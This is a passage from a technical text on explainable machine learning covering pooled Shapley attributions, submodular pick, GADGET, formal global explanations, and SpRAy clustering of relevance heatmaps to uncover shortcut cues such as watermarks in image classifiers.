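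The mean absolute value is 0.5 for both features, which correctly shows that they matter equally. Analysts usually draw these means as a bar chart. But the model $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, in which the inputs don't interact, has the same bars. The bars also combine how often a feature matters with how much it matters. Suppose a rare condition adds 5 to the output for one person in a hundred. Its Shapley value is 4.95 for that person and −0.05 for everyone else, so the mean absolute value is 0.099. A feature that moves everyone's output up or down by 0.099 has a bar of the same length.

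A summary plot keeps all the scores. Each feature has a row with one dot per input. The dot's position gives the score, and its colour gives the feature's value. For $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, the dots at +0.5 in the row for $x_1$ all have the colour for +1. For the product, both colours appear at both positions, so the score's sign must depend on something other than $x_1$. The rare condition would appear as a few dots far to the right.

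A dependence plot plots a feature's score against its value. When a feature doesn't interact with others, all inputs with the same value get the same score, so vertical spread suggests an interaction. In the product model, each value of $x_1$ has dots at both +0.5 and −0.5. Colouring the dots by $x_2$ separates them into a rising line where $x_2 = 1$ and a falling line where $x_2 = -1$. The coloured plot is the only one of the four summaries that shows what the model does, but the analyst had to choose the right feature to colour by.

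### What pooled attributions exposed in medical models

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2020), in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, applied such summaries to three medical problems. Their models combined many decision trees, for which they had found a fast way to compute exact Shapley values. In a model of mortality in the US population, the summary plot showed risk factors that were rare but had large effects. For several measurements, the few people with extreme values formed a long tail of dots towards higher risk, which a bar chart would have hidden.

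To find interactions without guessing at colours, they split each Shapley value into a main effect and a share for every pair of features. With $v(S)$ as before, the interaction value of features $i$ and $j$ is

$$\Phi_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{2\,(d-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the effect of adding both features minus the effects of adding each alone. The 2 in the denominator splits the interaction equally between $\Phi_{ij}$ and $\Phi_{ji}$. Subtracting all of a feature's interaction values from its Shapley value leaves its main effect. In the product model, the bracketed term equals $x_1x_2$, so the interaction value is half the output and each feature's main effect is zero.

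In the mortality model, high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. In a model of chronic kidney disease, a high white blood cell count raised the predicted risk more when blood urea nitrogen was also high. These findings describe the models. We would need other evidence to know whether they also hold for patients.

Lundberg and colleagues also grouped people by their attributions instead of their raw measurements. Two people with the same predicted risk, one because of age and the other because of blood pressure, will have very different attributions. Grouping by raw data requires deciding how many years of age count as much as ten points of blood pressure, and features the model doesn't use can dominate the result. Attributions share the same units and are close to zero for features with little effect. Using them, the researchers found distinct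 subgroups of the population with shared risk characteristics.

Their last tool monitors a model after deployment. It attributes the model's error on each case, instead of its output, to the input features, so a positive score means a feature made the prediction worse. The researchers plotted these scores over time for a hospital model that predicted how long procedures would take. As a test, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The overall error hardly changed, but the plot for one of the rooms changed abruptly. The plots also revealed two problems they had not planted. A spike for the general anaesthesia field came from a temporary fault in the hospital's records, and a slow rise for atrial fibrillation ablation, a heart procedure, showed that what the model had learned about it was going out of date. The method needs the true outcomes. A hospital knows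 the length of an operation within hours, but it may not have the outcomes for years when a model predicts mortality.

### Choosing a few explanations that cover the features

An analyst can also use the pooled scores to decide which explanations to read. The procedure in *Why Should I Trust You?*, called submodular pick, starts with a table $W$ in which $W_{ij}$ is the absolute weight of feature $j$ in the explanation of input $i$. For text, the overall importance of a word is $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$. The square root means that a word in a hundred explanations counts ten times as much as a word in one, if their weights are equal. The coverage of a set $V$ of explanations is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of them:

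$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbf{1}\bigl[\exists\, i \in V : W_{ij} > 0\bigr]\, I_j$$

Finding the set of a given size with the highest coverage is computationally hard, so the procedure builds the set greedily. At each step it adds the explanation that raises coverage most, until it reaches the number the reader is willing to look at. A feature adds to coverage only on its first appearance, so the gain from adding any explanation never increases as the set grows. This property, called submodularity, guarantees that the greedy set achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

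Suppose five documents have explanations that contain the words {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {2, 3}, {2} and {4, 5}, all with weight 1. The importances of the five words are 1, 2, 1.41, 1 and 1. The second and third documents tie for the highest coverage, 3.41, and the procedure picks the second. The third and fourth documents now add nothing, the first adds 1 and the fifth adds 2, so the procedure picks the fifth next. Together, the two chosen explanations cover every word except word 1.

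Ribeiro and colleagues tested the procedure with simulated users who had to choose between two classifiers. The researchers added ten artificial features that correlated with the label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. The two classifiers had nearly equal validation accuracy, but their test accuracy differed by at least five percentage points. The simulated users distrusted any artificial feature that appeared in the explanations they saw. They chose the better classifier more often when submodular pick selected the explanations than when the explanations were selected at random, especially when they saw only a few explanations.

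In another experiment, people without machine-learning expertise read explanations of the flawed classifier's predictions on posts about Christianity and atheism, and marked words for removal. After three rounds of removal and retraining, each taking a participant under four minutes, the classifier was considerably more accurate on the new collection of websites. It improved more when participants saw picked explanations than when they saw random ones.

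The procedure does not account for how the model used each feature. Given the four inputs of the product model, it picks one explanation and gains nothing from a second, because the first already contains both features. Someone who read only the explanation for (1, 1) would conclude that $x_1 = 1$ raises the output, which is false for half the inputs.

### Splitting the data where effects differ

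If an average hides opposite effects, the analyst can look for regions of the data where the effect is consistent and summarise each separately. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) does this with an algorithm called GADGET. Its simplest version starts with a curve for each row of the table, showing how the prediction changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. The average of these curves is a partial dependence plot.

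GADGET shifts each row's curve so that its average height is zero, which removes differences unrelated to the feature. It then measures how much the curves in a region $A$ disagree:

$$R_j(A) = \sum_k \sum_{i \in A} \bigl(h_i(t_k) - \bar h_A(t_k)\bigr)^2$$

Here $h_i(t_k)$ is the height of row $i$'s curve when feature $j$ has the value $t_k$, and $\bar h_A$ is the average curve in the region. The algorithm tries every way of splitting the region in two on each candidate feature and keeps the split with the lowest total disagreement. It then repeats the search inside each part. Herbinger and colleagues prove that $R_j$ reflects only interactions between feature $j$ and other features, and that the method also works with Shapley dependence plots.

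One test of GADGET used a neural network trained on data in which the effect of $x_1$ was $+3x_1$ when $x_3$ was positive and $-3x_1$ otherwise. The average curve for $x_1$ was almost flat. GADGET made one split, at $x_3 \approx 0$, and the curves within each half then agreed almost completely. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had a different effect on working days than on other days, and the overall curve represented neither effect well.

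More splits give more accurate summaries but also more plots to read. An earlier method, *REPID* (2022), handles one feature at a time, so it can produce different regions for each feature. *Effector* (2024), a software package, measures how much individual effects vary around each average curve to decide which features are worth splitting.

Because the search evaluates one split at a time, it can miss interactions among three or more features. In the model $x_1x_2x_3$, with every input +1 or −1, the slope for $x_1$ is $x_2x_3$. Splitting on $x_2$ or $x_3$ alone leaves equal numbers of rising and falling curves on each side, so neither split reduces the disagreement, although splitting on both would remove it.

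### Global explanations with guarantees

None of these summaries comes with a guarantee that the features it highlights are enough to determine the model's predictions. Another line of work defines an explanation as a small set of features $K$ and measures how well they do this. The local relevance of $K$ for an input $x$ is the probability that the model gives $x$ and a random input $z$ the same label, if $z$ has the same values as $x$ for the features in $K$. The global relevance is the average of this over all inputs:

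$$r(K) = \Pr\bigl[f(z) = f(x) \mid z_K = x_K\bigr], \qquad x, z \text{ random}$$

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that the global problem can be much easier than the local one, even though it concerns every input at once. An invented loan model that rejects only applicants with both high debt and low income illustrates why. The four combinations of debt and income are equally common. The table compares the global relevance with the local relevance for an approved applicant with high debt and high income.

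| Features in $K$ | Local relevance | Global relevance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Debt | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Income | 1 | 0.75 |
| Debt and income | 1 | 1 |

Adding debt to the empty set lowers the local relevance from 0.75 to 0.5, because the model approves three quarters of all applicants but only half of those with high debt. However, adding a feature to $K$ never lowers the global relevance, because when a group of inputs is split, the smaller groups are on average at least as uniform as the original, even if one applicant ends up in a more mixed group.

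Removing features never raises the global relevance, which makes a simple algorithm reliable. It starts with all the features and repeatedly removes the one whose loss lowers the relevance least, as long as the relevance stays above a chosen threshold. When no single feature can be removed, no combination can be either. With local relevance, the algorithm can stop too early, because removing two features together might be acceptable even though removing either one alone is not.

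Bassan and colleagues show that the global version can be computed in polynomial time for any model that makes predictions in polynomial time, if the probabilities come from a fixed dataset. The local version is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it exists unless P = NP.

The algorithm finds a set from which no feature can be removed, but a different set may be smaller. If the features are independent, a greedy method that adds them one by one can approximate the smallest global set. Its approximation guarantee depends on the size of the dataset and on how much each feature's contribution changes when others are present. For the smallest local set, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a bounded approximation unless P = NP, even when the dataset has only one point.

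This is compatible with the earlier result that an accurate global explanation may need to be exponentially complex. A set of features is much less than a full description of the model, because it leaves out how the model uses them. Relying on a fixed dataset also means that a feature can have high global relevance even if the model ignores it. If every row has a unique patient number, for example, that column alone has a global relevance of 1, because no two rows share a value.

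Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, object that a dataset covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and that adding features greedily can miss interactions. In the product model, for example, the global relevance is 0.5 with no features, 0.5 with either one and 1 with both, so adding the first feature gives no improvement. Removing features from the full set avoids this particular problem, because dropping either one lowers the relevance to 0.5.

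Their own method queries the model on inputs drawn from all possible combinations of feature values. It breaks the model's output into components, each belonging to a set of features that act together, and estimates the large components. For a model with two labels, the global relevance of $K$ is $(1 + W_K)/2$, where $W_K$ is the sum of the squared sizes of the components that involve only features in $K$. The method discards features with little influence and then checks every small set of the remaining features. The relevance of the set it finds is within a chosen margin of the best for that size, with a chosen probability.

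On neural networks trained on nine real datasets, the new method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for greedy addition. When greedy addition missed the best set, the relevance of its set was at most 0.018 lower, so the practical gain on ordinary data was small. For sets of five features, greedy addition took under a second, while the new method took between 4 and 41 minutes. The new method's advantage was clearest on artificial models built around interactions like the product. It also returned the same set in every run for all 45 combinations of dataset and set size, while greedy addition did so for 24.

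In a model trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in the US, the best three tests were whether the person was over 31, whether they were under 25 and whether they had more than two prior offences. Two random people with the same answers got the same prediction about 86% of the time. The calculation assumes that features are independent, but the two age tests are not, so it includes impossible people who are both over 31 and under 25.

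### When pooling fails

Correlated features cause trouble for most of these methods. Suppose a table lists height in both centimetres and inches, and the model uses only the centimetres. If the analyst fills in missing features from the whole dataset, the inches column correctly gets a score of zero, but the calculation relies on the model's output for people whose two heights disagree. If the analyst uses only plausible values, each column gets half the credit, so the unused column appears as important as the one the model uses. Herbinger and colleagues warn that predictions for unrealistic combinations of features can distort average curves, especially for flexible models such as neural networks. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) still list highly correlated inputs among the conditions that cause problems for explanation methods in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for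 Simulations*.

A model may also rely on one underlying factor through ten similar columns. Each column then has a short bar, and the factor looks unimportant. If the analyst knows which columns belong together, adding their ten scores within each row before taking absolute values better reflects the factor's importance.

The choice of baseline affects pooled scores as well as single ones. Suppose the analyst uses the fixed baseline (1, 1) for the product model instead of the average over the data. The Shapley values are (0, 0) for the input (1, 1), (0, −2) for (1, −1), (−2, 0) for (−1, 1) and (0, 0) for (−1, −1). The signed mean of each feature changes from 0 to −0.5 only because the baseline has the highest possible output, but the negative mean looks like a tendency to lower the output.

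Averaging over a whole dataset hides rare subgroups, and averaging within each subgroup helps only if the analyst knows where to divide the data. In *Towards Aggregating Weighted Feature Attributions*, Bhatt, Ravikumar and Moura (2019) instead averaged over a small neighbourhood for each prediction, made up of the ten training examples that had influenced it most, and weighted their attributions by influence. They scored the result by how many of the important features in a separate decision tree it recovered. For one neural network trained on Titanic passenger data, recovery rose from 63% with ordinary integrated gradients to 88%, but it fell in a few other cases. Agreement with the tree is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the tree was not the model under study.

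Images lack the shared columns that make pooling possible, which is why the average ship heatmap was so uninformative. Submodular pick has the same problem, because a patch of one image has no counterpart in another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest comparing patches by a property such as colour, but colour alone could group white sails with white clouds.

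## Grouping heatmaps to find a model's strategies

Photographs have no shared columns to average, but an analyst can still compare their heatmaps. If a classifier relies on the lower left corner in sixty photographs and on the animal in the rest, the heatmaps for those sixty will look alike. A clustering algorithm can separate these from the others without information about what is in the corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues used this idea to build spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which lets a person examine a few groups instead of thousands of heatmaps.

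### From heatmaps to groups

The analyst starts with one class, such as all the photographs labelled "horse", and computes an LRP heatmap of the "horse" score for each photograph. The photographs differ in size, so the analyst lays a grid of 20 by 20 cells over every heatmap and adds up the scores in each cell. This turns each heatmap into a list of 400 numbers, and the distance between two lists measures how different the heatmaps are.

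The next step is a graph that links similar heatmaps. Each heatmap gets a link to its $k$ nearest neighbours, where $k$ is about the logarithm of the number of heatmaps. The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ is among the nearest neighbours of $j$ or the other way round, and 0 otherwise. The weights form a matrix $W$. Adding up the weights of a heatmap's links gives its degree, $d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}$, and the degrees go on the diagonal of a second matrix, $D$. The graph Laplacian is the difference between the two:

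$$L = D - W$$

This matrix is useful because it measures how easily the graph splits. Suppose the analyst gives each heatmap $i$ a number $v_i$. Then

$$v^\top L v = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j)^2$$

This total is small when linked heatmaps have similar numbers. The eigenvalues of $L$, in increasing order, are the lowest totals possible when the squares of the numbers add up to 1 and each new set of numbers is at right angles to all the earlier ones. The first eigenvalue is always 0, because giving every heatmap the same number makes the total 0. If the graph consists of two unconnected pieces, the total is still 0 when each piece has its own number, so the second eigenvalue is 0 as well. In general, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of unconnected pieces.

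Real heatmaps rarely separate this cleanly, so the analyst looks for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump, called an eigengap. The analyst takes the number of eigenvalues before the jump as the number of groups.

Take four heatmaps in two pairs, and let the weights be graded similarities, with 1 within a pair and 0.1 across pairs. Every heatmap has degree $1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2$, so

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & -1 & -0.1 & -0.1 \\ -1 & 1.2 & -0.1 & -0.1 \\ -0.1 & -0.1 & 1.2 & -1 \\ -0.1 & -0.1 & -1 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

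| Eigenvalue | Numbers for the four heatmaps (before scaling) | What they separate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Nothing |
| 0.4 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | The first pair from the second |
| 2.2 | 1, −1, 0, 0 | The two members of the first pair |
| 2.2 | 0, 0, 1, −1 | The two members of the second pair |

Separating the pairs removes much less similarity between heatmaps than splitting a pair does. The gaps between successive eigenvalues are 0.4, 1.8 and 0, and the large gap after the second eigenvalue suggests two strategies. The signs in the second row show which heatmaps belong to each strategy.

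The result depends on how distinct the pairs are. If the similarity across pairs is $c$, the eigenvalues are 0, $4c$, $2 + 2c$ and $2 + 2c$. The gap after the second eigenvalue is the largest only when $c$ is below one third. At $c = 0.5$ the eigenvalues are 0, 2, 3 and 3, so the largest gap comes after the first eigenvalue, and an analyst would conclude that the model has a single strategy.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version, $L_{\text{sym}} = D^{-1/2} L D^{-1/2}$, which lets them compare classes with different numbers of images. In the example, normalising divides every eigenvalue by 1.2. A standard clustering algorithm then uses the eigenvectors, the sets of numbers in the table, to assign each heatmap to a group. A second algorithm, t-SNE, can plot the heatmaps as points on a flat map, with similar ones close together. Finally, a person looks at some heatmaps and photographs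 from each group and works out what they have in common.

### Horses, boats and aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to each of the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC 2007, for both the Fisher vector classifier and the neural network. For the Fisher vector classifier, "horse" had the lowest second eigenvalue of any class, with clear gaps after the third and fourth. The groups corresponded to four strategies:

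- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting a source tag in upright photographs
- detecting a source tag in wide photographs
- detecting hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding

The researchers already knew about the tag from reading heatmaps. The hurdles were another case of the classifier using the setting instead of the animal. The network's heatmaps for the same photographs formed one connected cloud, and clustering the photographs themselves also produced one. This clustering grouped the photographs by colour and composition, so the tag, which covers very few pixels, had no effect.

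The hurdles also show why attributions are more informative here than accuracy. Both models recognised a larger share of horses in photographs with hurdles, but the heatmaps indicate that the network did not use the hurdles. Its heatmaps had high scores on the horse in mid-jump and the rider's knees. Horses photographed from the front as they jump are easy to recognise, and such photographs happen to contain hurdles.

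"Boat" had the second-lowest value for the Fisher vector classifier. In its main group of unusual heatmaps, the evidence for "boat" came from the water, and the boats often counted against the label because they covered the water.

The analysis of the network revealed the padding artefact that the researchers had missed when reading heatmaps. In the class "aeroplane", several of the smallest eigenvalues had large gaps between them. One small group had its highest scores along the top and bottom edges of the image, where there was no aeroplane. The network accepts only square inputs, so the researchers had scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the remaining space by repeating the border pixels. For an aeroplane in flight, this produces smooth bands of blue, which the network had learned to treat as evidence for an aeroplane.

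To test this, the researchers filled the space in other ways and measured the change in the "aeroplane" score. For aeroplane photographs, every alternative lowered the average score, random noise most and a uniform sky blue least. For photographs of other things, sky-blue bands raised the score, while noise, mirrored image content and cropping lowered it. The increase was larger for the roughly 3,800 wide photographs, which need bands at the top and bottom, than for the 900 or so upright ones, which need them at the sides. Photographers who point a camera at the sky usually leave out the ground, so empty top and bottom edges are a better sign of an aeroplane than empty sides.

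These changes are interventions, so they establish that the padding affected the output. In a separate measurement, however, most of the network's positive evidence for this class lay on the aeroplane itself, and the bands added to that.

### Ranking a thousand ImageNet classes

A person can compare the eigenvalues for 20 classes by eye, but ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) therefore scored each class by how well its heatmaps separate into groups, and inspected the highest-scoring classes first. The network was VGG-16, a widely used image classifier.

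The score comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares the distance between groups with the spread inside them. If each heatmap had a single coordinate $y_i$, the separability of a grouping $C$ would be

$$R(C) = \frac{\sum_k (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sum_k \sum_{i \in k} (y_i - \mu_k)^2}$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average of group $k$ and $\mu$ is the average of all heatmaps. Two groups at the positions {0, 1} and {9, 10} have a separability of 40.5, while {0, 1} and {2, 3} have a separability of only 2. In practice each heatmap has several coordinates, taken from the eigenvectors of the Laplacian, and the analysis looks for the directions in which the groups separate best. Nobody knows the right number of groups in advance, so the class score $\tau$ is the average of $R$ over a set $\mathbb{K}$ of different groupings:

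$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|} \sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C)$$

To check the ranking, the researchers looked for suspicious cues in 103 classes: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. The score was a good guide to which of the top 20 classes contained a cue, but it did little better than chance in the other two sets, and a few of the lowest-scoring classes contained cues too. An analyst can therefore use the ranking to decide which classes to inspect first, but not to assume that the rest are free of cues. The researchers decided for themselves what counted as a cue, because ImageNet has no list of its flaws.

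The class "laptop" stood out at the top because of a large group of near-identical pictures. They showed the lid of the same computer-generated laptop, from the same angle on a white background, with a different design on each lid. Other groups revealed these cues:

| Class | What the images in the group shared |
|---|---|
| Garbage truck | A watermark in the lower left corner |
| Carton | A watermark in Chinese characters across the centre, and another in Latin letters at the lower right |
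| Mountain bike | A grey border and a watermark |
| Stole (a kind of shawl) | The head of a shop mannequin |
| Jigsaw puzzle | The outline of the cut pieces, printed over a picture |
| Swimming trunks | Bare male upper bodies |

Some of these are debatable. The outline of the pieces makes a picture a jigsaw puzzle, and for many images in the class nothing else does. A high score also does not mean that a group is suspicious. Anders and colleagues divided the heatmaps for swimming trunks into 32 groups. The two that contributed most to the score contained perfectly good pictures of swimming trunks, and the group with the upper bodies came third. A person who knows the subject has to decide which patterns are legitimate.

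The cues also differed in how much they affected the model's predictions. The researchers inserted several of them into every validation image from 100 classes. The jigsaw pattern made accuracy collapse. The garbage truck watermark hardly changed it, which surprised the researchers because the watermark had high scores in the heatmaps. The two results are compatible, because a watermark can add to the evidence for "garbage truck" when a truck is already in the picture but still be too weak to make the model classify a photograph of a dog as a garbage truck. The Latin watermark on the cartons also had little effect. It appears in many ImageNet classes, so it is weak evidence for cartons in particular, and it is near the edge, where cropping during training may often have removed it.

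A test with planted cues gives a better idea of what the ranking misses. Anders and colleagues trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, colouring 20% of the examples of a single digit for each network. They then coloured every validation image to see how much each network relied on colour. The separability score was high for 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9. For all of these except 1, the network's accuracy on the coloured images fell below 30%. The networks for 2 and 4 had barely learned the cue, and their scores were correctly low. The exception was the network for 8, which often mistook coloured digits for an 8 but had a score close to zero. The method therefore missed a network that used the cue, even in this very simple setting.

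### Models trained without labels

For a classifier, an analyst can explain the score for one class and group the heatmaps of that class's images. Networks that learn to play games have no classes, but an analyst can explain each action they choose. Lapuschkin and colleagues recorded about 95 seconds of play for each of their two Atari networks and grouped the heatmaps of the chosen actions. The groups followed the phases of the game. In Breakout, one large group covered the early phase, when the wall was mostly intact, and another covered the end, when the ball was bouncing around above the wall. In Pinball, the network spent about 30% of the time steering the ball to a switch at the top right and about half the time moving it up and down through a switch at the top left. The second phase produced two groups, one for when the ball was high and one for when it was low. Grouping the screen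 images directly produced many more, smaller groups, because the screen also changes in ways that don't affect the network's choice.

Other models learn from unlabelled data to turn an image into a list of numbers, called a representation, which engineers then use for many different tasks. Such a model has no "horse" score to explain. In the 2025 paper *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, Jacob Kauffmann and colleagues instead explained why a model's representations of two images were similar, by attributing the similarity to pairs of regions, one from each image. They found that a model of medical images could represent two chest X-rays as similar because both had writing on them. Such a flaw is more serious than one in a single classifier, because every system built on the representation can inherit it. It is also harder to survey, because a set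 of 1,000 images has 1,000 heatmaps for one class score but 499,500 pairs.

### Recovering a known cue

The ImageNet study does not show how accurately the groups match a real cue, because nobody knows exactly which images contain one. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested this on images where they knew whether a cue was present. They mainly studied methods for correcting models that rely on spurious cues. Most of these methods require labels showing which training images contain the cue, and in practice nobody has these labels. Delzer and Bender therefore used SpRAy to produce them and measured how well the methods worked with the results.

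They deliberately made the task hard. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images in two equal classes. In one version, the cue was in 2% of one class and 98% of the other, which leaves two groups of only ten images that go against the trend. In the other version, the cue was in half of one class and 2% of the other, which leaves one such group. A fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles under the microscope, was naturally imbalanced. The researchers trained a network on each version, grouped its attributions within each class and labelled the images by group. The accuracy in the table is the share of images in each labelled group that belonged there.

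| Task | Cue | Small groups | Accuracy, small groups | Accuracy, other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Background brightness | Two | 100% and 82% | 100% and 100% |
| | | One | 100% | 98–100% |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | Two | 20% and 58% | 99% and 99% |
| | | One | No usable labels | No usable labels |
| Blond or not | Gender | Two | No usable labels | No usable labels |
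| | | One | No usable labels | No usable labels |
| Cancer in tissue samples | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | Two | 73% in one class, no usable labels in the other | 100% in one class, no usable labels in the other |
| | | One | 82% | 65–100% |
| Maturity of follicles | Size of the follicle | One, about 8% of images | 63% | 76–97% |

The method worked well only for background brightness, a simple cue that fills most of the picture. It did worst on the faces, where ten images of people who were not smiling had a bold watermark. The group that was supposed to contain those ten had 30 images, and only six of the 30 belonged there.

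Delzer and Bender had expected SpRAy to do better, since it was first demonstrated on a watermark. But in that demonstration the tag was either present or absent, and it appeared in about a fifth of the horse images. Here every face image had a watermark that varied only in opacity, on a continuous scale, and the group of interest was 2% of its class. The heatmaps of so few images, which also differ in other ways, may not share a pattern that distinguishes them from the rest.

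Some of the failures look less bad if the goal is to find unknown behaviour. In the tissue samples, the method grouped images by a black bar that covered part of some pictures and happened to occur in only one class. It grouped the blond faces by background colour. The researchers were looking for other cues and had no labels for studying these two. But both may be real patterns in how the networks worked, and an auditor would want to know about them. The study measures whether SpRAy recovers a particular cue, which is a stricter requirement than finding something worth investigating.

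The test also favored the method, because Delzer and Bender knew what each cue was and tried many settings until the groups matched it. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they drew the boundaries by hand on maps of the data. They doubt that someone who didn't know the cue, or even whether there was one, could have got the same results.

Errors in the labels can harm later attempts to correct the network. On the follicle images, one correction method raised the network's average accuracy across groups from 72.5% to 79.8% when it used the true labels, but lowered it to 68.8% when it used the labels from SpRAy. Another method did slightly better with the SpRAy labels than with the true ones, so label quality does not fully explain these differences.

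### Choices that decide the outcome

The analyst has to make several choices before any groups appear, and usually has no correct answer to check them against.

In Delzer and Bender's experience, the most important choice was the layer at which to compute the attributions. SpRAy can group the scores of internal units instead of pixel heatmaps, and deeper layers tend to represent more complex properties. For background brightness, an intermediate layer separated the groups better than one near the output. For the watermark, the colour cast and the follicles, the best layer was usually the last or second to last before the output. Anders and colleagues saw a similar pattern in ImageNet. The laptop lids and the grey borders, which look much the same in every image, separated best at the pixel level, while "swimming trunks" separated best at the fourth layer they tried. An analyst who doesn't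 know what the cue is can't know which layer will show it, and has to try several.

Resolution had less influence in the original study. Lapuschkin and colleagues obtained much the same groups from PASCAL VOC with grids of 5, 10, 20 and 50 cells on each side. A coarse grid usefully ignores small shifts, but it can also mix a small cue with whatever is next to it, because one cell of a 5 by 5 grid covers 4% of the image. Combining colour channels can also obscure a cue. Analysts often add up the red, green and blue scores before drawing a heatmap, but Anders and colleagues kept them separate for the coloured digits because the cue was a difference between channels.

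The number of neighbours in the graph limits how small a group can be. If each heatmap has $k$ neighbours, a group of $k$ or fewer can't be a separate piece, because every member has at least one neighbour outside it. For a class of 500 images, the natural logarithm gives a $k$ of about 6, so a group needs at least seven members. Even a group of ten stands apart only if its members are all much closer to each other than to anything else. Lowering $k$ would help separate small groups, but it would also break the large ones into pieces.

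The number of groups is the easiest choice to get wrong when the eigenvalues rise smoothly, without a clear gap. Maps of the data can also mislead in this case. Delzer and Bender found that UMAP, a popular alternative to t-SNE, separated the groups more sharply but also tended to split the largest one into several parts. Someone who didn't know how many strategies to expect could have mistaken these parts for different strategies. The researchers recommend drawing several maps and comparing them. They also couldn't judge the settings by how the heatmaps looked. Clear heatmaps of faces often led to poor groups, while rather ugly heatmaps of the squares led to good ones. The quality of the groups seemed to depend on whether the patterns were consistent within a group and different between groups.

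Comparing heatmaps cell by cell can also separate images in which the model uses the same cue, if the cue appears in different places. In a heatmap with only four cells, a tag in the first cell gives (1, 0, 0, 0), a tag in the second gives (0, 1, 0, 0), and a horse in the third gives (0, 0, 1, 0). The distance between any two of these is $\sqrt{2}$, so the two tags are as different from each other as either is from the horse. This is probably why the source tag produced two groups, one for upright and one for wide photographs, since shrinking both to the same square puts the tag in different cells. A person can easily merge two groups with the same tag, but a cue that can be anywhere in the picture might be scattered over so many groups that none stands out.

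Attributions at a deeper layer can reduce this problem. Many networks have channels, which are sets of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different positions. If the analyst sums each channel's scores over all positions, a channel that responds to tags gets the same total wherever the tag is. Delzer and Bender used attributions from concept relevance propagation, which can also produce a separate heatmap for each channel, but they still could not recover the more complex cues.

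### Grouping internal activity instead

Another approach skips the attributions and groups inputs by the activity they cause inside the network. *Cluster Paths* (2025) does this separately at several layers and describes each input by its path, the sequence of groups it falls into, such as "group 3, then group 1, then group 7". The network treats inputs with the same path similarly at each of those layers. Paths can also show where two inputs begin to differ, which a single set of SpRAy groups does not. In a test with a planted colour cue, the paths reflected the cue and broke down when the researchers removed it.

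Grouping by activity has a drawback, because a network can register a property without using it. Suppose the last layer has one unit for tags, with activity 5, and one for horses, with activity 3. If the weights from these units to the "horse" score are 0 and 1, their contributions to the score are 0 and 3. The tag has no effect on the output, but grouping by activity would still separate tagged from untagged photographs, while grouping by attribution would not. A cue can also matter to the output but cause only a small part of the total activity.

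Anders and colleagues found a case that may be of this second kind. They added a small grey patch to a quarter of the aeroplane images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and trained a network on them. They then searched for the patched images by measuring how far each image's activity lies from the average, along the direction in which the activity varies most. This did barely better than chance. When they instead put the patch on images of other things and labelled those "airplane", the same method ranked every one of them above the ordinary aeroplanes. A mislabelled frog has unusual activity for an aeroplane, while a patched aeroplane still has activity similar to that of other aeroplanes. The method looks in only one direction, so a finer grouping of the activity might have picked out the patch. Anders and colleagues did not run SpRAy on the same network, so their experiment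 doesn't show whether attributions do better.

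## Finding the concepts behind the heatmaps

After an algorithm has grouped similar heatmaps, a person still has to work out what the network recognised in the highlighted regions. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. LRP highlights the black eye and a red stripe on the bird's head, but doesn't show whether their colour or their shape mattered. Comparing heatmaps across bird species doesn't help much, because they nearly always highlight the head or upper body.

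Readers tend to fill this gap with what they already believe. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) lists confirmation bias among the weaknesses of local explanations. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which people saw identical explanations and confidently drew opposite conclusions.

### One heatmap for each internal unit

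Concept relevance propagation, or CRP, splits a heatmap into the contributions of individual internal units, usually channels. It has three steps:

1. Choose an output, such as the score for "dog", and run LRP backwards from it to a layer inside the network. Adding up a channel's relevance over all positions gives its contribution to the score.
2. Keep the relevance of one channel in that layer and set the relevance of all the others to zero.
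3. Continue backwards to the pixels. The result is a heatmap of the evidence that reached the output through that channel.

In the notation used earlier for LRP, the only addition is a switch $\delta_k$, which is 1 if neuron $k$ belongs to the chosen set $\theta$ and 0 otherwise:

$$R_i(x \mid \theta) = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, \delta_k R_k$$

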